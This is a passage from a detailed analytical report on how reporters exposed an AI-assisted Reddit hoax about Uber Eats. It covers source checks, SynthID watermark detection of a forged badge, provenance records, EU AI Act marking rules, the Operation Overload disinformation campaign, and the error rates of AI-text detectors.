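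Asking for a colleague was a better test, because a forger working alone can't easily supply one. Newton asked whether any current or former coworkers could help him understand the document. A real leaker might refuse to name a current colleague, who could report them to the company, but an engineer with access to so many projects could probably have suggested someone who had already left. The poster's reply, "Not really", didn't prove anything, but Newton writes that he was growing suspicious by then, and the reply led him to test the badge with the AI tool.

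The phone call Bitter requested would have tested something similar, because a caller has little time to ask an LLM how a dispatch system works before answering a follow-up question. The poster refused the call and stopped replying when Bitter asked more questions about the files.

Shultz also lost contact with the poster after pressing them about the document. In the passage of the Hard Reset article that Pixel Envy quotes, Shultz gives this exchange as the reason for knowing that the allegations were fabricated. The exchange was a good reason to distrust the poster and the document, but it is weaker evidence about the allegations, because a frightened insider might also delete an account when a reporter starts to sound hostile. Pixel Envy itself adds that the post offered no evidence and was clearly inconsistent, a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the poster's behaviour on Signal.

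### People who knew Uber

Newton admits that the document "initially fooled" him. On TBPN he called AI "a superpower for motivated reasoning", according to TBPN Digest, meaning that anyone with a theory can now produce convincing material to support it. Motivated reasoning is also a risk for a reporter who receives such material and wants it to be true. Newton needed someone with more knowledge of the subject and less interest in the scoop to read the document.

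Newton sent the document to a former engineer at a ride-hailing company, who found various mistakes in it. The engineer told him that companies don't talk or work like this, and that they don't put sinister plans to exploit people and evade regulators in writing. The last objection is the weakest, because companies do sometimes write down things that look terrible later. The objections to the language and format are stronger, because someone who has read many such documents at work can recognise a bad imitation. But Newton doesn't say that the engineer had worked at Uber, so this was a judgement about how the industry writes and not about one company's files.

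In Newton's account, this check came after the poster said goodbye, so the poster probably never heard the objections. Newton also published the whole document, which let other engineers look for mistakes.

A company accused of cheating its drivers has a strong reason to deny it whether or not it is true, so Uber's answers were better evidence when other people could check them. Outsiders had no way to check spokesperson Noah Edwardsen's statement to The Verge that the claims were fake. But thousands of current and former employees could have contradicted Uber's statement that Uber Eats badges don't exist, and the former employees who spoke to Newton agreed with the company.

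Newton also thought it appropriate that Uber and DoorDash denied everything without hedging, since they were so sure of their position. A flat denial is slightly better evidence than a vague one, because a company that knew a genuine document was circulating would risk a lot by calling it fake when the reporter might find a second copy. However, an executive can sincerely deny something and still be wrong about what one of the company's teams is doing.

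These conversations would have cast serious doubt on the badge even without any AI tool. In the article that newscontroller copied, Parmar suggests that the poster might have got away with the forgery by using a different image generator. That would have avoided Google's watermark, but not the mistake about the name on the card. Harry Campbell's objection to the claim about priority delivery, which Restaurant Business reported, also required no AI tool, only the post and some knowledge of how delivery apps work.

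### The image and the name

Newton, Welle and Business Insider each ran the badge through Gemini, and each got the answer that AI had probably made or altered it. The first version of The Verge's article, which Slashdot quotes, gave three reasons from Gemini: an engineer's badge would carry the Uber logo instead of the Uber Eats one, some words were slightly misaligned, and the colour was warped at the edge of the green border.

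The first reason turned out to be right, but The Verge was wise to withdraw all three, as it did in the correction that techyes reproduces. An LLM asked what is wrong with a picture will usually find something, and a badly printed genuine card can also have crooked words. Newton warns that AI systems are notoriously unreliable at recognising their own output. Searching for a watermark is a separate process, so The Verge could keep its conclusion after dropping its original reasons.

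The NBC News reporter's photograph of her own badge was the clearest evidence of how the poster had made the fake one, because it showed what the poster had put into Google's software, whereas a watermark can show only that someone used the software. Anyone could compare the two pictures by eye, but reporters from two newsrooms first had to discuss a source whom both might have been pursuing for a story. By the time they compared the pictures, the poster had closed the Signal account and given no explanation.

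As a last test, Newton demanded a name and a LinkedIn profile, and the poster left at once. Many genuine sources would also refuse, so the refusal alone would not have shown that the poster was a fraud. But after the watermark result, it was reason enough to stop pursuing the story.

A name would only have been a start, because a LinkedIn profile is easy to fake. If the poster had supplied one, Newton would have had to find a former colleague independently and ask whether the engineer existed. He would then have had to check whether that engineer was the person on Signal, since a hoaxer could use a real Uber employee's name. Tech Policy Press describes a general problem for reporters and fact-checkers, who must now establish more facts before they can rely on any one of them, because the websites, documents, public records and phone voices they once used to check a claim may also be fabricated.

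### Why a long document now proves less

How strongly evidence supports a source depends on how much more likely a real leaker is than a hoaxer to produce it. Statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio. The same long technical report is strong evidence if real leakers are 40 times as likely as hoaxers to send one, but weak evidence if they are only twice as likely.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose newsrooms receive 10,000 anonymous tips, 2,000 from real insiders and 8,000 from hoaxers. One insider in five can send an 18-page internal report. One hoaxer in 200 will forge such a report if it takes weeks, compared with one in ten if it takes minutes.

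The likelihood ratio falls from 20% ÷ 0.5% = 40 to 20% ÷ 10% = 2. Suppose reporters ask everyone who sends a report for a colleague who can confirm it. Three in ten insiders can provide one, and one in a hundred hoaxers can too, perhaps with a friend's help.

| What the reporter has | Real insiders | Hoaxers | Chance the source is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report, when forgery takes weeks | 400 | 40 | 91% |
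| A report, when forgery takes minutes | 400 | 800 | 33% |
| A quickly forged or real report, and a colleague | 120 | 8 | 94% |
| A quickly forged or real report, but no colleague | 280 | 792 | 26% |

The first two rows have the same number of insiders with reports. A report has lost most of its value only because there are now 20 times as many forged reports.

Asking the source for a colleague was worthwhile, as the last two rows show. A confirmed colleague raises the chance that the source is real from 33% to 94%, while a refusal lowers it only to 26%, because most real insiders also refuse. Newton was right to treat "Not really" as a reason for further checks and not as proof of a hoax.

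The high figure for a colleague depends on the reporter finding that person independently. If the source just passes on another Signal account, nearly any hoaxer could play the colleague too, and the third row would be worth no more than the second.

Reporters were already wary of leaked documents when forging one took longer. Newton has been cautious about them since the *60 Minutes* forgeries of 2004, and the Macron leak of 2017 gave further reason for caution.

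### Operation Overload and the cost of checking

Alexios Mantzarlis worried about the time reporters lose to fakes. He compared this effect of the hoax to that of Operation Overload, a Russian campaign that sends fakes to the people whose job is to expose them. Nothing connects the campaign to the Reddit hoax, but it is the best-documented case of someone deliberately wasting journalists' time.

CheckFirst, a Finnish research organisation, named the campaign in *Operation Overload* (2024). It found that more than 800 organisations, many of them news outlets, had received emails and social media mentions urging them to verify dubious claims, mostly aimed at undermining Ukraine, France and Germany. The messages came with fake videos, screenshots and pictures of graffiti. The operators also planted the same material on Telegram, X and their own websites, so a reporter who searched for it would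 find it in several places. This undermines the rule that a story needs a second source, because the apparent second source comes from the same operators as the first.

According to CheckFirst, the operators wanted to divert journalists' resources, but they could also gain from being caught. A fact-checker who publishes an article about an obscure fake may show it to many people who would otherwise never have seen it. This risk was much lower with the Reddit post, which already had tens of thousands of upvotes when reporters exposed it.

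CheckFirst's third *Operation Overload* report, from mid-2025, recorded more than 700 targeted emails and nearly 600 separate fakes since September 2024. The operators often used AI to make the material. They imitated journalists' voices and misused the identities of over 180 people and institutions. Bluesky had acted against most of the accounts involved, while X had done much less.

The campaign was still running in late 2026. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer and Smirnova, 2026), an analysis for the German research organisation CeMAS, documents 141 different videos from between 30 June and 28 August about German state and local elections. The videos carried the logos of established media and falsely accused 53 politicians of murder, corruption, fraud and addiction, among other things. In November the same network turned to Spain's general election, according to The Insider's *Russia’s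 Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), which calls the operation "Matryoshka". The videos again imitated reports by major media, claimed that aid to Ukraine was ruining European economies, and suggested that Spain should leave the European Union.

Researchers are fairly sure that the campaign serves Russian interests, but less sure who runs it. The suspects in earlier reports that Meyer cites are Social Design Agency and Struktura, two Russian companies that carry out influence campaigns for the presidential administration. The evidence includes similar tactics, shared distribution networks, and a leaked presentation that includes a Telegram channel from the campaign. France's agency for foreign digital interference and the EU's diplomatic service use the more cautious term "pro-Russian".

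The effect on newsrooms is also uncertain. ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, judged the results poor in *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025). Fact-checkers in south-east Europe reached a similar view in SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, which describes the campaign there as "Still Active, No Longer Overloading". One plausible reason is that a fact-checker who has already seen fifty short videos with stolen logos and a request to check them can dismiss the next one very quickly.

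The Reddit poster sent far less material, but the material didn't follow a pattern that reporters already knew. The poster also answered messages and offered new evidence on request. Each newsroom therefore had to check the claims from scratch. Such hoaxes could become a serious burden if many people made them, though one case isn't enough to predict that.

Fewer organisations are available to share the work. The Social Science Research Council's *Duke Reporters' Lab 2026 census* (2026), a summary of an annual count of fact-checking projects, lists 10 that opened in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped posting. The total fell from 441 at the end of 2025 to 437 on 1 June 2026. The drop is small, and most of the projects check public claims rather than confidential leaks, but the supply of fakes is growing.

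### Advice on verifying leaked documents

Recent guidance mostly recommends asking the sort of questions the reporters asked, with software as an aid. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University report based on a workshop, starts from the fact that AI can now generate almost anything a reporter might use as evidence, including documents and whole websites. Chen, one of its authors, also wrote a guide to tools for checking material, which separates authentication (establishing where an item came from) from verification (establishing whether its content shows what somebody claims).

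An image test showed that the badge was fake, but reporters had to ask people who knew the business to learn anything about the accusations. An unedited photograph of a real Uber card would have passed the same test without showing that the company kept a desperation score.

The Global Investigative Journalism Network's (GIJN) *AI Detection Reporting Guide* teaches seven categories of detection for journalists on deadline. Its writer, Henk van Ess, wants reporters to ask questions before they use a tool, starting with where the material came from. In a later GIJN article, he said that "60 to 70% of visual forensics is human, not tech". The January investigation fits that estimate well enough, though nobody can measure the share precisely. Jones expects that the AI industry will probably have to solve the problem of verifying documents itself. Better watermarks would help, but reporters couldn't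 use them to judge whether an engineer would ever write such a report.

The Intercept (2023), in an excerpt from Micah Lee's book *Hacks, Leaks, and Revelations*, recommends checking leaked data case by case against public information. This advice is especially useful for the AllocNet-T document, which named a "Marketplace Dynamics Group" and a "Behavioral Economics Division". A reporter could have searched for public profiles or job advertisements that mentioned either one. Finding nothing wouldn't have proved that they didn't exist, but finding a former member would have given Newton somebody to call.

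*The SIFT method*, a guide from the European Broadcasting Union, covers public searches of this kind. SIFT stands for stopping before sharing, investigating the source, finding better coverage and tracing a claim to its origin. The last step is the most revealing for the Reddit post because every article about the desperation score led back to the same anonymous account.

The guide also has a "stop at the login" rule, under which journalists should not enter private databases without permission to verify a source. A reporter therefore couldn't legitimately have searched Uber's systems to settle the matter. The guide tells journalists to consult their legal department before using leaked material. That advice applied to the AllocNet-T document, since Shultz believed a newsroom would have committed libel by publishing the document's claims about Uber.

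## What the hidden watermark in the badge could prove

Gemini's watermark check showed that somebody had edited or generated the picture of the badge with Google's AI. It couldn't identify that person, and it had no bearing on the text of the post. Concluding that the badge was fake also required other evidence, because a real photograph can get the same watermark when someone touches it up with a Google tool.

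### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID uses two neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's paper on the system, calls them the encoder and the decoder. The encoder changes the pixels of a finished picture too slightly for people to see, in a pattern that depends on the picture. The decoder gives any picture a score, which is high if the picture seems to contain such a pattern. Because the encoder needs only the finished picture, Google can use it with every image model it releases.

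In simplified form, the training looks for the encoder f and the decoder g that make the average of this sum as small as possible:

error(g(τ(f(x))), "marked") + error(g(τ(x)), "unmarked")

Here x is a picture, f(x) is its marked copy, and τ is a random everyday change such as cropping. The first term grows when the decoder misses a mark after the change, and the second grows when it detects a mark that isn't there. Training must also keep the visible difference between x and f(x) below a fixed limit. A looser limit would make the mark sturdier, but people might notice it.

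To turn the score into a yes or no, engineers choose a threshold. They could run the decoder on 10,000 unmarked pictures, for example, and set the threshold so that only 10 of them score above it, a false positive rate of 0.1%. Gowal and colleagues also describe a way to express confidence in a single result:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unmarked pictures)

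If none of 9,999 unmarked pictures scored as high as the badge, the p-value would be 1 in 10,000, meaning that an unmarked picture would very rarely score that high. The system can also withhold a result when the evidence is unclear. The answers that Newton and Welle quoted from Gemini contained only a sentence, with no p-value.

### How often the mark survives

DeepMind tested a version called SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common changes to them, first at random strengths and then at the most severe. With the false positive rate set at 0.1%, the decoder found the mark in these shares of the marked pictures:

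| Change to the picture | Random strength | Most severe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| Spatial changes, such as cropping | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.06% |
| All 30 changes, on average | 99.98% | 99.72% |

Only the severe combinations made detection noticeably worse, and the decoder still missed only one marked picture in 50. The next best system, WAM, averaged 83.37% at the most severe strengths. DeepMind also had people look for flaws in 1,000 AI-generated pictures, with and without marks, and SynthID-O added the fewest flaws of the systems compared.

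These results are excellent, but they come from Google's own tests of SynthID-O, a version for partner companies. The paper gives no comparable figures for the version that marked the badge, which Google uses in its own products. Google has since opened a public website for checking watermarks, but Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no accuracy rates in its documents either. The published tests also cover only everyday changes, while heavy editing can damage a watermark and people can remove one on purpose.

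### The Verge's correction

Google added a check for the watermark to the Gemini app on 20 November 2025, as Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Until then, only selected testers could look for it. If the poster had sent the badge two months earlier, most reporters could not have run the test that Newton and Welle ran in January.

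The watermark check runs in the same chat window as everything else Gemini does, so it is easy to confuse two very different answers. When a user uploads a picture and asks whether AI made it, Gemini's language model can describe what looks odd about the picture, or the app can run the watermark decoder. Either way, the answer sounds confident. Sometimes one reply combines both. When Google announced a similar check for videos, it said that Gemini scans for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning".

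The Verge first published Gemini's remarks about the badge's logo, lettering and border. Its correction, in the copy on techyes, distinguishes this "text response about the content" from the search for a watermark. The remarks were a guess. A chatbot may give different reasons when asked again, and nobody has published how often it finds such faults in photographs of genuine badges. The watermark decoder gives the same file the same score every time, and its makers can measure how often an unmarked picture scores that high.

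The answer that The Verge kept began "Based on a digital watermark analysis", suggesting that it came from a watermark check. A language model could write those words without running the check, although nothing suggests that this happened with the badge. Google's public website avoids this problem because it runs only the decoder and reports whether it detected a watermark.

### What the result proved about the badge

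Newton got almost the same answer as The Verge. He wrote in Platformer that, according to Gemini, "most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI". The word "edited" is important because it means the badge could have been an existing image altered with Google AI.

The poster had offered a picture of an employee tag with the name blurred. If a real engineer had photographed a real card and asked a Google tool to blur the name, the encoder would probably have marked the picture, and Gemini could have given Newton much the same answer. The result therefore proved that the poster hadn't sent an untouched photograph, but it didn't prove that the card was fake. A real engineer who had only hidden their name could have explained the edit, but the poster left instead.

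Uber's statement that no such cards exist addressed whether the card was real. The other missing evidence was the original photograph, which showed a journalist's own badge and which the poster had apparently altered. NBC News' *A person claiming to be a food delivery company 'whistleblower'* shows the two pictures side by side. If the poster did start from that photograph, "edited" was the correct part of Gemini's answer.

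Newton and Welle had received the same picture and both ran the check, so if the decoder had wrongly detected a pattern, both would probably have got the same wrong answer. Their agreement mainly rules out a mistake by one reporter, such as uploading the wrong file. The low false positive rate is a better reason to trust the result.

The check also couldn't identify the poster, because it showed reporters only that the mark was present. A SynthID mark can also carry a hidden message, and SynthID-O has room for 136 bits, enough to give every picture ever made its own number. Gowal and colleagues explain that such messages can help tell different models and customers apart, but they don't list what Google's own products store there, so it is unclear whether Google could trace the badge to an account.

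The watermark in the badge could not show who or what wrote the post. The poster could have edited the badge with Google's software and written the post without AI, or with another company's LLM. Reporters had to test the text separately, with much less reliable tools.

### Why finding no watermark proves little

If the poster had made the fake badge with another company's image tool, Gemini would probably have found no watermark. OpenAI, for example, did not add SynthID to its images until May 2026.

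Suppose newsrooms receive 100 untouched photographs of real badges and 100 forgeries, 30 of which were made with Google's tools. At the published error rates, the watermark check would flag practically all of those 30 and, on average, 0.1 of the real photographs, so a flagged picture would almost certainly be a forgery. The other 70 forgeries would pass, as would nearly all the real photographs. A picture that passed would have a 41% chance of being forged, compared with 50% before the check.

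A clean result becomes more useful as more companies watermark the pictures their tools make. If the check covered the tools behind 80 of the 100 forgeries, a picture that passed would have only a 17% chance of being forged. But this assumes that forgers ignore watermarks when choosing their tools. Careful forgers would avoid tools that add them, so a clean result would be least reassuring for the most serious forgeries.

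Google tells users on its website, "This is not a general AI detector." According to Rijo, Google explains in its FAQ that an AI-made file may go undetected because it came from a model without SynthID or because later changes weakened the signal. Google also acknowledges that the system can, very rarely, detect a watermark in a file that never had one.

### The fake Maduro picture

The same check exposed a much more widely shared fake that weekend. On Saturday 3 January, American forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and a picture soon spread that seemed to show soldiers leading him from a plane. Gemini detected SynthID in it, according to an AFP report carried by RNZ (2026).

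The picture's apparent maker backed up the result. PolitiFact reported that an analyst had traced the picture to an X user, Ian Weber, who wrote on 5 January that he had created it with AI. Weber didn't name the tool in that message, so it confirms that he used AI but not that the AI was Google's.

The picture also suggests that marks survive less well online than in DeepMind's tests. PolitiFact checked uncropped copies, and Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, reported that Google's image search flagged "certain versions". Neither gives a failure rate, but a picture that thousands of people have cropped, screenshotted and reposted may go through more changes than any picture in laboratory tests. The badge was an easier test of the watermark because reporters received it directly from the person passing it off as real.

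Watermarks exposed only some of the weekend's fakes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1333* cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which counted at least seven fake or manipulated Maduro visuals with more than 14 million views in total. The database entry mentions SynthID for only some of them. Fact-checkers could also compare the pictures with genuine ones. SeeCheck's *This viral image of President Maduro’s arrest is AI-generated* points out that Maduro wore a grey tracksuit in the photograph Donald Trump published and different clothes in the fake.

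The watermark mattered more in the Maduro case because the picture was presented only as a photograph of the arrest, while the badge gave at most indirect support to the accusations in the post.

### Signed records of where a picture came from

The main alternative to a watermark is a signed record attached to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard for these records, which companies call Content Credentials. Software that makes or edits a picture records what it did, and the software's maker signs the record with a secret digital key. Other people can use a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether anyone has changed it.

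Such a record can show much more than a watermark check. The example in OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* lists the company that issued the record, the image model, and the time of creation to the second. A similar record on the badge could have shown Newton when somebody made the image, and a date after the post went up would have been revealing.

However, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that the record can disappear when people upload a file, change its format or take a screenshot. A watermark is part of the pixels and often survives these steps. The badge reached reporters through a messaging app, so a record might well have been lost on the way. Even if one had survived, Gemini couldn't have read it in January, because Google didn't add that ability until May, as Indicator reported.

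Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* notes that Content Credentials also work for content made without AI. A camera could sign an ordinary photograph, which would be evidence that the picture came from a camera. But a record of the time and device could help an employer find a confidential source. Nor would the signature prove that a badge was real, because a camera would also sign a photograph of a printed forgery.

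### Which companies mark pictures in late 2026

Watermark checks now work across some companies but not all. Kohli (2026) announced Google's public detection website on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. According to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, the site detects SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". Simons adds that Gemini still recognises only Google's marks, and OpenAI's checker only OpenAI's. A reporter who repeated Newton's test in Gemini today could therefore miss a badge made with ChatGPT that the new website would detect.

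Other large companies use separate systems, and DeepMind's near-perfect figures don't apply to all of them. EBU (2026), a survey of detection tools by the European Broadcasting Union, describes Meta's Content Seal watermark and a checker from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each works only on its own company's content. In July, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own pictures after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

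A newsroom that received the badge now would have to try at least three websites and look for Content Credentials, and a forgery from a model that doesn't mark its images would still pass every check. Uploading the file could also put confidentiality at risk. Google's website requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. It deletes each upload after giving the result, but keeps a digital fingerprint of the file for 24 hours. The risk is small for a picture already on social media but more serious for a document that could expose its source.

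### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires companies to mark the synthetic images, audio, video and text their AI systems generate with a mark that software can read. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, while older ones had until 2 December, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. The EBU survey's statement that all AI-generated content has needed a label since August is therefore too broad.

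The grace period ended three days ago, on the date Jarovsky (2026) covers in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The duty would not have affected the badge, because Google was already marking its pictures voluntarily. It could matter more for other tools a forger might choose, and for text such as the AllocNet-T document. OpenAI announced in October that it was extending its marking to text in the EU to comply with the law. But Article 50(2) applies to the companies that provide AI systems, and a forger can still look for a tool whose maker ignores it.

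Software is also exempt if it only assists with editing and doesn't substantially change what the user put in. Blurring the name on a real card might qualify, but replacing a broadcaster's logo with Uber's and adding a new job title almost certainly would not.

The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reported in *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) that the EU was still drafting common technical standards and detailed rules for checks that work across companies. Until those rules are ready, companies can't be sure whether a mark that only their own checker can read is enough.

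## What AI-text detectors said about the post

An LLM probably wrote or at least reworded the post, but the tools The Verge tried gave conflicting answers. The Verge ran all 586 words through five AI-text detectors and three general chatbots, according to the article that techyes reproduces.

| Verdict | AI-text detectors | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Likely AI-generated | Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram | Gemini, Claude |
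| Human-written | ZeroGPT, QuillBot | – |
| Undecided | – | ChatGPT |

The Verge published no scores, so it is unclear whether GPTZero, for example, was nearly certain or only just over the line.

Business Insider's detectors flagged the files the poster sent to Alex Bitter, but those results don't cover the post. Newscontroller's copy of the article doesn't name the detectors or the files. If the AllocNet-T document was one of the files, the result agrees with what Newton's engineer said about it.

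In the same article, Parmar calls detection software notoriously bad at recognising AI text. That is true of some detectors, but recent tests have found others to be very accurate.

### Predictable words and trained classifiers

An LLM writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so another language model usually finds its text easy to predict. The simplest detectors measure this. One that *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes calculates the average log-likelihood of a text:

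average log-likelihood = [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + … + log p(word n)] ÷ n

Each p is the probability that the language model assigns to a word based on the words before it. If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the average (using natural logarithms) is −0.77. If they have probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.05, it is −2.76. The first score is higher, so the detector would rate the first three words as more likely to be AI-written.

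This method can fail because people also write predictable sentences. A person's complaint about an employer may score much like LLM text if it uses stock phrases. LLM text can also score as surprising if the user asked for something odd, because the detector evaluates the text without the user's instructions.

GPTZero and Pangram use trained classifiers. Developers give a neural network many texts labelled as human-written or AI-written, and adjust it until it gives the AI texts higher scores. Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching ones from an LLM. For a real Reddit confession about a bad employer, they could have an LLM write another of the same length on the same subject. Because the subjects match, the classifier has to learn differences in the writing rather than in the topics.

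A classifier can pick up patterns that no single measure of predictability would catch. But it depends on its training examples, so its developers have to keep adding text from new LLMs. It also gives no reason for its score that a reporter could check.

### Error rates on untouched text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews and novels. Four LLMs each wrote a matching set. With the threshold halfway up each detector's scale, these were the errors:

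| Detector | Human texts flagged as AI | AI texts missed, depending on the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |

An older open-source classifier, trained on the output of GPT-2, flagged 95% of the human texts at the same threshold. General claims that detectors do or don't work therefore mean very little without the name of the detector.

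The post's length favoured detection. News articles in the study averaged 460 words and résumés 790. At thresholds tuned to the collection, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1% of the human news articles and none of the résumés, and Pangram did better still. Neither kind of text much resembles an angry confession, but *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested both detectors on 200 AI-generated texts, including Reddit posts, and 200 human texts, and both classified all 400 correctly. A detector that makes no mistakes on 200 human texts could still have a true false positive rate of about 1.5%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (3 ÷ 200).

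Emily (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objects to Pangram's announcement that it made no false positives on 25,996 student essays, because perfect results often mean that something is wrong with a test. For example, the detector may have been trained on the same texts. That could also affect Jabarian and Imas's results, since their human texts came from public collections.

In *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, Whitcomb (2026) ran Pangram on two unpublished novels of about 35,000 words each, written years before ChatGPT, and it flagged nothing. Pangram can't have trained on the novels, but the test shows only how it handles one person's style.

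There is less evidence on the other detectors The Verge used. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) used 49 samples. On text from the Chinese LLM DeepSeek, Copyleaks scored 99.7%, QuillBot 95.4% and GPTZero 94.1%, and neither Copyleaks nor QuillBot wrongly flagged a human text. After software paraphrased the AI text to make it sound human, Copyleaks fell to 71%, QuillBot to 58% and GPTZero to 52%. QuillBot's "human" verdict on the post is therefore some evidence against AI authorship, but much weaker evidence if somebody had reworked the text.

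ZeroGPT's verdict deserves very little weight. *Originality.ai Outperforms in Peer-Reviewed Study on AI Text Detection in Academic Writing*, a post on a rival company's blog, reports that a study of academic abstracts put ZeroGPT's accuracy at 64.35%, compared with 98.15% for GPTZero. The percentages fit a set of 216 texts, 144 of them AI-generated. Labelling every text in that set as AI would have been more accurate than ZeroGPT, at about 67%.

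A detector's strengths also vary from one test to the next. Originality.ai missed many AI texts in Jabarian and Imas's study but rarely flagged human writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the detector caught more AI text than its rivals but also flagged more human writing. That study ranked Pangram first of seven detectors and GPTZero second.

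### Edited and disguised text

Detectors have much more trouble when a person and an LLM both contribute to a text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 306 research paper abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before LLMs could have helped write them. They had Gemini either rewrite each abstract or write a new one from the paper. Then they put the results through a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to evade detectors. The table shows the share flagged by each tool, including GPT-5 Nano, a small general LLM they tested for comparison.

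| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human abstracts | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Human abstracts that Gemini reworded | 64.4% | 37.6% | – |
| New abstracts by Gemini | 97.4% | 84.3% | – |
| All Gemini versions | 80.6% | 55.8% | 64.9% |
| All Gemini versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% | 69.5% |

The second row is the most relevant to the hoax because Pangram would quite likely have flagged the confession even if a person had written it and asked an LLM to improve the prose. In the study, Gemini was told to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like", which goes well beyond correcting grammar, so a light spelling check might have produced fewer flags.

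The last row shows that a "human" verdict does little to rule out a careful forger. Jabarian and Imas used a different humanizer, StealthGPT, and found Pangram much harder to evade, but GPTZero missed around half or more of the altered texts in most categories. Pangram's resistance evidently depends on the humanizer. Three detectors flagged the post, so the poster may not have used a humanizer.

Detectors are also poor at estimating how much of a mixed text came from an LLM. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a test of 81 essays with Turnitin, a detector that many universities use. Turnitin may overestimate small amounts of AI use and underestimate large ones.

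The false positive rate also depends on which labels count as a detection. GPTZero and Pangram can call a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives under the "AI" label. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts. It is unclear from The Verge's phrase "likely AI-generated" which label the post received.

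### Why a chatbot's verdict is weaker

GPT-5 Nano flagged nearly half of the abstracts that people had written without AI. It flagged 64.9% of Gemini's versions, only 1.4 times the rate for the human originals. If half of a set of abstracts were AI-written, a flag from GPT-5 Nano would raise the chance that a particular abstract was AI-written from 50% to 58%.

When someone asks a chatbot whether AI wrote a text, it doesn't normally calculate the probability of each word, and its developers haven't trained it specifically for this task. Its answer is a guess, like Gemini's remarks about how the badge looked. Detector developers, by contrast, can measure their tool's error rate on texts whose origin they already know.

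Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT are usually much more capable than GPT-5 Nano, so they may have been more accurate about the post than GPT-5 Nano's figures suggest. Without a comparable test of the versions The Verge used, their answers add little to the results from GPTZero and Pangram. Gemini's success with the badge doesn't show that it can detect AI-generated text, because the app found a watermark in the image.

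### Short texts and second-language writers

Short texts give a detector less evidence. In Jabarian and Imas's test of passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts, depending on the category, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Whitcomb quotes Pangram's own figure of about 0.02% for texts of 50 to 99 words. These figures cover different text lengths and versions of Pangram, so they don't necessarily conflict. But a detector would be a poor way to check the poster's Signal messages, some of which were only one or two words long.

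In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram rated a section of about 300 words from one of his essays 100% AI-written with high confidence. It then rated the whole 5,000-word essay, including that section, 100% human with high confidence. deBoer says that no LLM wrote or edited any of it. Pangram scores a long text in segments before giving an overall label, so changing where the text begins and ends can change the result. The "100%" is therefore a poor guide to how likely a verdict is to be right.

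People writing in a second language may face a greater risk of false accusations, because a predictability test could well penalise them if they keep to common words and familiar phrases. Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?*, argues that a well-known 2023 finding of bias against non-native English writers is out of date because Pangram and GPTZero didn't exist then. GPTZero did exist, since it was released in January 2023, but today's versions are very different.

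The newer tests found few or no false positives. Pangram reported none among English learners in the student essays, although the company ran that test itself. Whitcomb cites an independent check of 150 *Pan African Review* articles from before 2024, none of which Pangram flagged. In the study of academic abstracts, Originality.ai's detectors correctly classified 99.07% of texts by non-native authors and missed no AI text, so all their mistakes were false positives.

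For the hoax, the bigger concern is that a second-language writer might ask an LLM to rewrite a long post before publishing it. The poster's messages and comments were in poor English, which would be an obvious reason to do this. Pangram could then have been right about the post's wording even if the poster had supplied every idea in it.

### Experienced readers

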